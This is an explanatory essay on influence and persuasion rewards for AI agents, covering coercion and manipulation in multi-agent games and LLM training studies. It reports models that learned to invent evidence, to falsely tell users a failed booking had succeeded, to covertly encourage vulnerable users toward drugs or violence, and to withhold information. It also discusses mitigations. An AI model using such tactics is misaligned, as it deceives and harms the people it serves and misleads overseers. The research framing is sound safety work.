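The score for each question is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and the persuader's belief reward is half the change in the average score. A rise from −0.4 to 0.2 earns 0.3. The persuader also receives a reward for the outcome, from 3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, because otherwise it could please the listener without asking for a decision. In 120 test scenarios, the persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the best version without the belief reward and 25.8% for the best model without this training. None of the three questions is about whether the persuader's claims are true or the proposal would be good for the listener.

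In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied what a speaker says to earn such a reward. A language model acting as prosecutor argues for conviction in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, and a language model acting as juror reports how likely it is to convict. This prosecutor is free to lie, unlike the one in the judge example. Its reward is the rise in the juror's probability of convicting over three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

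When the juror started at 10%, training the smaller of the two main models increased the juror's average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points. The juror therefore ended at about 96% on average, although the strength of the evidence varied between cases. Invented claims grew from about one per trial to more than six. The trained prosecutors also invented more when they played house sellers and nutritionists, roles they had not trained for.

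The tactics most strongly associated with larger rises included misrepresenting evidence, inventing evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind, but also logical argument. The reward did not distinguish logical argument from the other tactics. Not every invented claim was a deliberate lie, because training also made the models worse at recognizing such claims. The models could be taught to recognize them almost perfectly, but this barely reduced their use of misleading and coercive tactics.

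A penalty of 0.3 for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic worked better. For the smaller model, it reduced the number of kinds used per trial by 57%, but the rise in the juror's probability improved by only 27% during training, compared with about 75% without the penalty. Training first on clean examples from a stronger model raised the reduction to 72% and the improvement to 31%. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it counts each kind of tactic only once per trial, so invented claims after the first add nothing to the penalty.

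### Model listeners and people

These rewards all come from the responses of language models, which may not react as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with its actual effect on human readers. Every model agreed only slightly with the human results. The models gave more weight to staying on topic and sounding credible, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement. A speaker trained on a model's reactions may therefore learn arguments that work less well on people.

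Some of what the model learns can still carry over to games with people. Zhang and colleagues had 16 volunteers play five games of Werewolf each, with six AI agents per game. The volunteers cast an average of 0.39 votes per game against the strongest agent when the trained model rewrote that agent's messages, and 0.54 when it didn't. The agent won 44.1% of games with the rewriting and 41.3% without, a small difference for 80 games.

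## When rewarded influence becomes coercion or manipulation

Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors that learned to invent evidence because their reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards convicting. The basic influence reward doesn't favour a particular outcome, but it also doesn't distinguish between ways of changing another agent's behaviour. Agents might therefore learn to threaten and mislead each other as readily as they learn to cooperate.

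### Five ways to move a neighbour

Suppose a neighbour in Harvest can earn 5 by staying in its patch and expects to earn 3 in the next one. It stays if nobody interferes. The table gives made-up examples of how an influencer could get it to leave.

| What the influencer does | Neighbour's return if it stays | Neighbour's return if it leaves | Change from being left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs it that the next patch is really worth 8 | 5 | 8 | +3 |
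| Helps by making the next patch worth 8 | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Bargains, offering a favour worth 4 if it leaves | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Coerces it by threatening a fine of 50 if it stays | −45 | 3 | −2 |
| Manipulates it into wrongly believing that the next patch is worth 8 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

Coercion changes another agent's choice by threatening its payoff. The neighbour still reasons well under the threat, since leaving really is its best option. Manipulation interferes with the reasoning itself, here through a false belief. If the neighbour responds equally strongly in all five cases, the influencer earns the same influence reward in each.

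*Inter-Agent Influence* similarly defines coercion between AI agents as threatening and imposing costs. It notes that an AI agent may not experience harm, but another agent can still threaten the tasks it has to complete and the tools it depends on.

Bargaining and coercion can be hard to distinguish because the difference depends on what the neighbour could otherwise expect. Suppose the influencer usually cleans the river in Cleanup, but now refuses until the neighbour leaves the apples. This is a threat if the neighbour was entitled to count on the cleaning, and an offer if it wasn't. The influence reward can't distinguish the two because it compares only the actions open to the influencer.

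### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is harder to define. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes it using four criteria. A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would increase its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour can be explained as reasoning or planning towards some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On one definition the paper discusses, the system harms a person if they would have been better off overall had it not acted.

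An influence reward gives an agent an incentive to influence the other agent by design, because its reward depends on how the other agent responds. But having an incentive doesn't mean the agent acts on it. Carroll and colleagues add that an untrained network could manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. One proposal, based on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. An agent with a model of other agents comes close to meeting these conditions, since the model predicts how others would respond to each alternative. However, the agent uses these predictions to calculate its reward after acting, and need not use them to choose its actions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a system on the basis of its designers' intentions,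 its purpose or its foreseeable effects. If foreseeable effects are enough, a designer who rewards an agent for every change it causes in others' behaviour could be responsible for the manipulative changes too.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by its covertness. Someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but does not agree has been coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips and other emotional manipulation can happen in the open. The criterion is also hard to apply to the small networks in Cleanup and Harvest, which may have nothing that corresponds to awareness. Coercion is easier to study there because it can be defined by payoffs alone.

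Judging whether influence is harmful requires a view about which changes are bad. A program that teaches mathematics has to change its students' beliefs to be useful. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by relying on people's inertia. This is arguably both beneficial and disrespectful of their autonomy.

### The argument from effect size

An influence reward increases with the size of an agent's effect on others, and threats, obstruction, withheld information and induced dependence can all have large effects. A capable enough learner finds whatever earns the most reward, so the worry is that it will use these tactics unless its extrinsic reward or the other agents' responses make them less rewarding than the alternatives.

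The fining beam shows that the opening premise is true of the basic reward. Suppose an agent has to face a neighbour to hit it. The neighbour leaves the orchard with probability 0.95 when the influencer faces it and 0.05 when it does not. If the influencer does each half the time, the marginal policy is an even split, and either action earns

0.95 · log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 · log₂(0.05/0.5) = 0.880 − 0.166 = 0.714 bits

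Suppose instead that there is no beam, and the influencer turns towards the neighbour to signal that apples have grown elsewhere. If the neighbour leaves with the same probabilities, the influencer again earns 0.71 bits. The formula uses only the probabilities, so the neighbour's reason for leaving doesn't affect the reward.

The influencer also gives up little reward by making the threat. It loses 1 when it fires the beam but nothing when it turns, and it doesn't need to fine a neighbour that leaves. Even if it fires whenever the neighbour stays, it loses an average of only 0.05 per threat. For the neighbour, a fine of 50 outweighs the loss of five apples once the chance of being hit exceeds 10%. The influencer loses more early on, because an untrained neighbour has not yet learned that an agent facing it may fire.

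But the two rewards are equal, so they give the agent no reason to prefer coercion. We can predict that agents will threaten each other only if harmful tactics have larger effects than helpful ones, are easier to learn, or earn more reward in some other way.

### Which harmful tactics earn the reward

The reward favours intermittent threats over constant ones, because it shrinks as the influencer becomes predictable. If the influencer in the orchard faces its neighbour 95% of the time, its average reward falls from 0.71 to 0.17 bits. If it guards the orchard without a break, it earns nothing, even though it completely controls whether the neighbour can eat.

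A reward for changing another agent's choices does not always reward obstruction. If a neighbour keeps walking into an obstacle, its choices have not changed, so the influencer gets no reward until the neighbour turns away. Rewards based on the other agent's next state, such as EITI, can reward the obstruction immediately.

Obstruction can also build up from many small choices. In one layout studied by Yang and colleagues, an assistant rearranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and then stood in it. They also prove a general condition under which an assistant disempowers a bystander, based on actions that increase the user's empowerment over time but reduce the bystander's. For example, if the assistant takes ten more of these actions than a reference assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, the bystander loses at least 5 bits in total from them. The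 bystander ends up worse off unless the assistant's other actions make up the difference. The harm therefore depends on how often the trained assistant takes such actions, not just on whether the environment allows them.

Like guarding the orchard, never speaking earns no influence reward. But withholding some information can increase the reward. Suppose an apple is present 80% of the time, and only the speaker can see it. An apple gives the listener a reward of 1 and the trip reduces its reward by 0.7, so the listener goes only if the chance of an apple is at least 70%. If the speaker announces every apple, the listener goes 80% of the time, and the average influence is 0.72 bits.

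The speaker can raise this to 1 bit by announcing apples in only half of all steps. When the speaker is silent, the chance of an apple is then 60%, so the listener stays where it is. The listener's average gain falls from 0.24 to 0.15 per step, which is still more than the 0.10 it would earn without messages, so it has no reason to stop listening. The speaker has gained influence by making the listener worse informed, without saying anything false.

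The clearest example of induced dependence comes from a hostile game character designed by Guckelsberger and colleagues. Even when it could heal the player, it pushed the player into lava and blocked the way back. Once the player was close to death, it began healing the player, but never enough for the player to escape. Keeping the player alive preserved the character's own influence, and when the researchers reduced the weight on its own empowerment, it let the player die. The formula also explicitly rewarded the character for reducing the player's empowerment, so the experiment does not test an influence reward alone.

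Harmful tactics can therefore earn influence, but not in proportion to the harm they do.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

There is stronger evidence that learners find harmful tactics when those tactics do earn more reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what language models learn when their reward is users' approval. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models and learned over several rounds from the equivalent of their thumbs up and thumbs down.

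In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. The model learned to do so within a few rounds.

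Few real users would respond like this, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to win over in this way. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but the result held without that hint. This model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and a tester could easily miss behaviour aimed at so few users.

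Here the incentive is clear, and the simulated users are harmed without recognizing it. The model's intent is less certain. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it often justified steering users as being for their own good. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they did not use real users. They also rewarded their model for approval rather than influence. An influence reward would be equally large for talking a user into taking drugs and for talking them out of it, if the behaviour changed by the same amount. The study therefore supports the premise about capable learners, but not the claim that harm has the larger effect.

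Later work found similar learning against other AI systems. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning to play a negotiation game against a much larger, fixed model, GPT-OSS-120B. The small model's reward rose while its opponent's fell, because the large model accepted misleading proposals. Such skills can transfer to other listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, a small model trained against one listener also became more persuasive with two others. The trained prosecutors of Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise carried their inventions over to new roles.

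### What could hold an influencer back

Extrinsic reward is the less dependable of the two restraints the argument allows for. In the orchard, it encourages the threat, because a neighbour that goes away leaves its apples behind. It would discourage the threat only if the influencer needed the neighbour for something, such as cleaning the river, or if the neighbour could punish threats by firing back.

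The other restraint is retaliation. In the negotiation game, opponents trained with Advantage Alignment had learned a kind of tit-for-tat, and the small model could not exploit them. Its best response was to cooperate, and it learned to do so. The same learner may therefore exploit one partner and cooperate with another, depending on whether the partner retaliates.

Partners can also refuse to deal. *Inter-Agent Influence* includes a task in which two language models negotiate a meeting time for their users. One model, the influencer, followed a prompt either to negotiate fairly or to use one kind of influence.

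| Influencer's instructions | Got its preferred time | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | – |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Threats often worked, but they ended in no deal almost as often, which was the worst outcome for both users. The coercion runs were shorter, so longer talks might have produced more agreements. An influencer whose reward was the agreed time would have good reason to prefer deception to threats. An influencer rewarded for influence could also gain when talks broke down, because a partner that walks away has changed its behaviour.

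### What nobody has measured

Jaques and colleagues concede that influence can be non-cooperative, but report that it increased cooperation in their experiments. Their main evidence is collective return, which cannot rule out coercion because threats that kept an agent away from the apples in Harvest could raise the group's total reward. They also adjust scores for inequality, which makes widespread exclusion less likely, but they do not report how often agents used the beam or what happened to the influenced agents.

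No published experiment appears to have measured coercion under an influence reward. *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026) reports finding no earlier work specifically on coercion between AI agents. Its own agents acted on prompts instead of learning from an influence reward.

The lack of reported coercion is therefore weak evidence that it does not happen. Even if someone had inspected five runs closely and found no coercion, the true rate could still be as high as 45% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. A better test would train groups with and without the influence reward, and with and without a working beam. Researchers would count how often an agent leaves after another turns to face it, and check whether leaving lowers its reward. If the influence reward increased these departures only when the beam worked, threats would be the likely cause.

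### Limiting influence to messages

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid the problem because listeners can ignore any that don't help them. The example of the judge showed one gap in that argument. Threats show another, because the agents that send messages in Cleanup and Harvest can also fire the beam at listeners that ignore them.

Suppose the neighbour that earns 5 by staying and 3 by leaving receives a symbol meaning that the speaker will fine it with probability 0.5 if it stays. The expected value of staying is then 5 − 25 = −20. The message is useful to the neighbour, because it does 23 points better by obeying than by ignoring it, but the neighbour is still 2 points worse off than if the speaker had left it alone. Listeners are free to ignore messages only when the speaker cannot punish them for doing so.

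The remedy also depends on listeners that keep learning. GPT-OSS-120B could reject misleading proposals, but its weights were fixed, so it could not learn from accepting them.

### Counting the influencee's gains

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* criticizes the influence reward because it rewards changes in behaviour regardless of how they affect anyone's return. Jaques and colleagues themselves suggest, as future work, a form of "empathy" in which agents would estimate how their actions affect another agent's expected return. In the orchard, this estimate would distinguish the threat from the helpful signal.

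A reward that counted gains but ignored losses would also create a new problem, because an agent could increase its reward by hurting its neighbour and then helping it. Suppose an influencer pushes a neighbour into lava, which lowers the neighbour's expected return from 10 to 2, and then heals it, which raises the return to 4. Compared with doing nothing at that moment, healing adds 2, so the influencer would receive 2 for healing and lose nothing for pushing. An advantage gate that only reduces the reward for harm would not fully prevent this. Counting the loss as well gives −8 + 2 = −6, so the influencer would no longer gain from the sequence.

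Even then, the influencee's valuation may be wrong. In the study by Williams and colleagues, simulated therapy users gave good ratings to advice that harmed them, so a reward based on their satisfaction taught the model to manipulate them. The calculation also leaves out effects on bystanders.

### Requiring honesty

A rule against false statements would exclude the lie about the next patch but not coercion, because a threat can be honest. It would also allow the speaker to withhold apples. Carroll and colleagues add that people can manipulate each other with the truth. Someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane can tell them about recent crashes.

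Williams and colleagues saw a learned version of this when they tried to repair the booking assistant by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Questions like that aren't false, and they were harder for the filter to catch. Mixing ordinary safety data into the therapy model's training improved its test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total.

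Enforcing honesty is difficult too. In the approval tasks of *Inter-Agent Influence*, 57% of persuasion attempts contained a false claim, although the prompt forbade making things up.

### Removing the reward for some routes of influence

Removing the beam is the simplest way to prevent agents from using it to threaten each other, but it also removes fines, which can support cooperation, as when agents in Harvest fine those that eat too much. Agents without a beam can also still block each other's way.

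Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the agent's reason to misuse its abilities while leaving the abilities alone. They call part of an environment, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their method calculates the agent's return as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default behaviour. The agent can still respond to that part, but it gains nothing by changing it.

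They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route would give 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. A path-specific objective calculates reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing them brings no benefit and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for another reason, the agent takes the short route, and the objective gives it no reason to help them.

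In the orchard, a designer could treat the neighbour's position as delicate. The training program would then count the influencer's apples as if the neighbour had stayed, so driving it away would not raise the count. The influence reward is harder to correct because it consists entirely of changes in the neighbour's behaviour, and ignoring all of them would leave no reward.

The designer would instead have to separate influence that works through fear of a fine from influence that works through information. One way is to predict how the neighbour would respond if no agent could fine it. Suppose it would then leave with probability 0.05 whether or not the influencer faced it. The influencer would earn no reward for the threat but would still earn 0.71 bits for the signal about apples. This requires a model of a neighbour that does not fear the beam. The designer would also need a similar correction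 for every other harmful form of influence, such as blocking or withholding information.

Farquhar and colleagues also point out that someone has to choose the default behaviour. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't identify how much of an effect comes through each route, so the method needs a causal model and additional assumptions. These are easier to justify in a simulator than in the real world.

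The method also does nothing to prevent harm that happens as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on simulated programs that recommend articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the change in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But the preferences still shifted, as they did even when the programs picked articles at random. Similarly, an influencer with no reason to drive its neighbour away could still crowd it out of the orchard while collecting apples.
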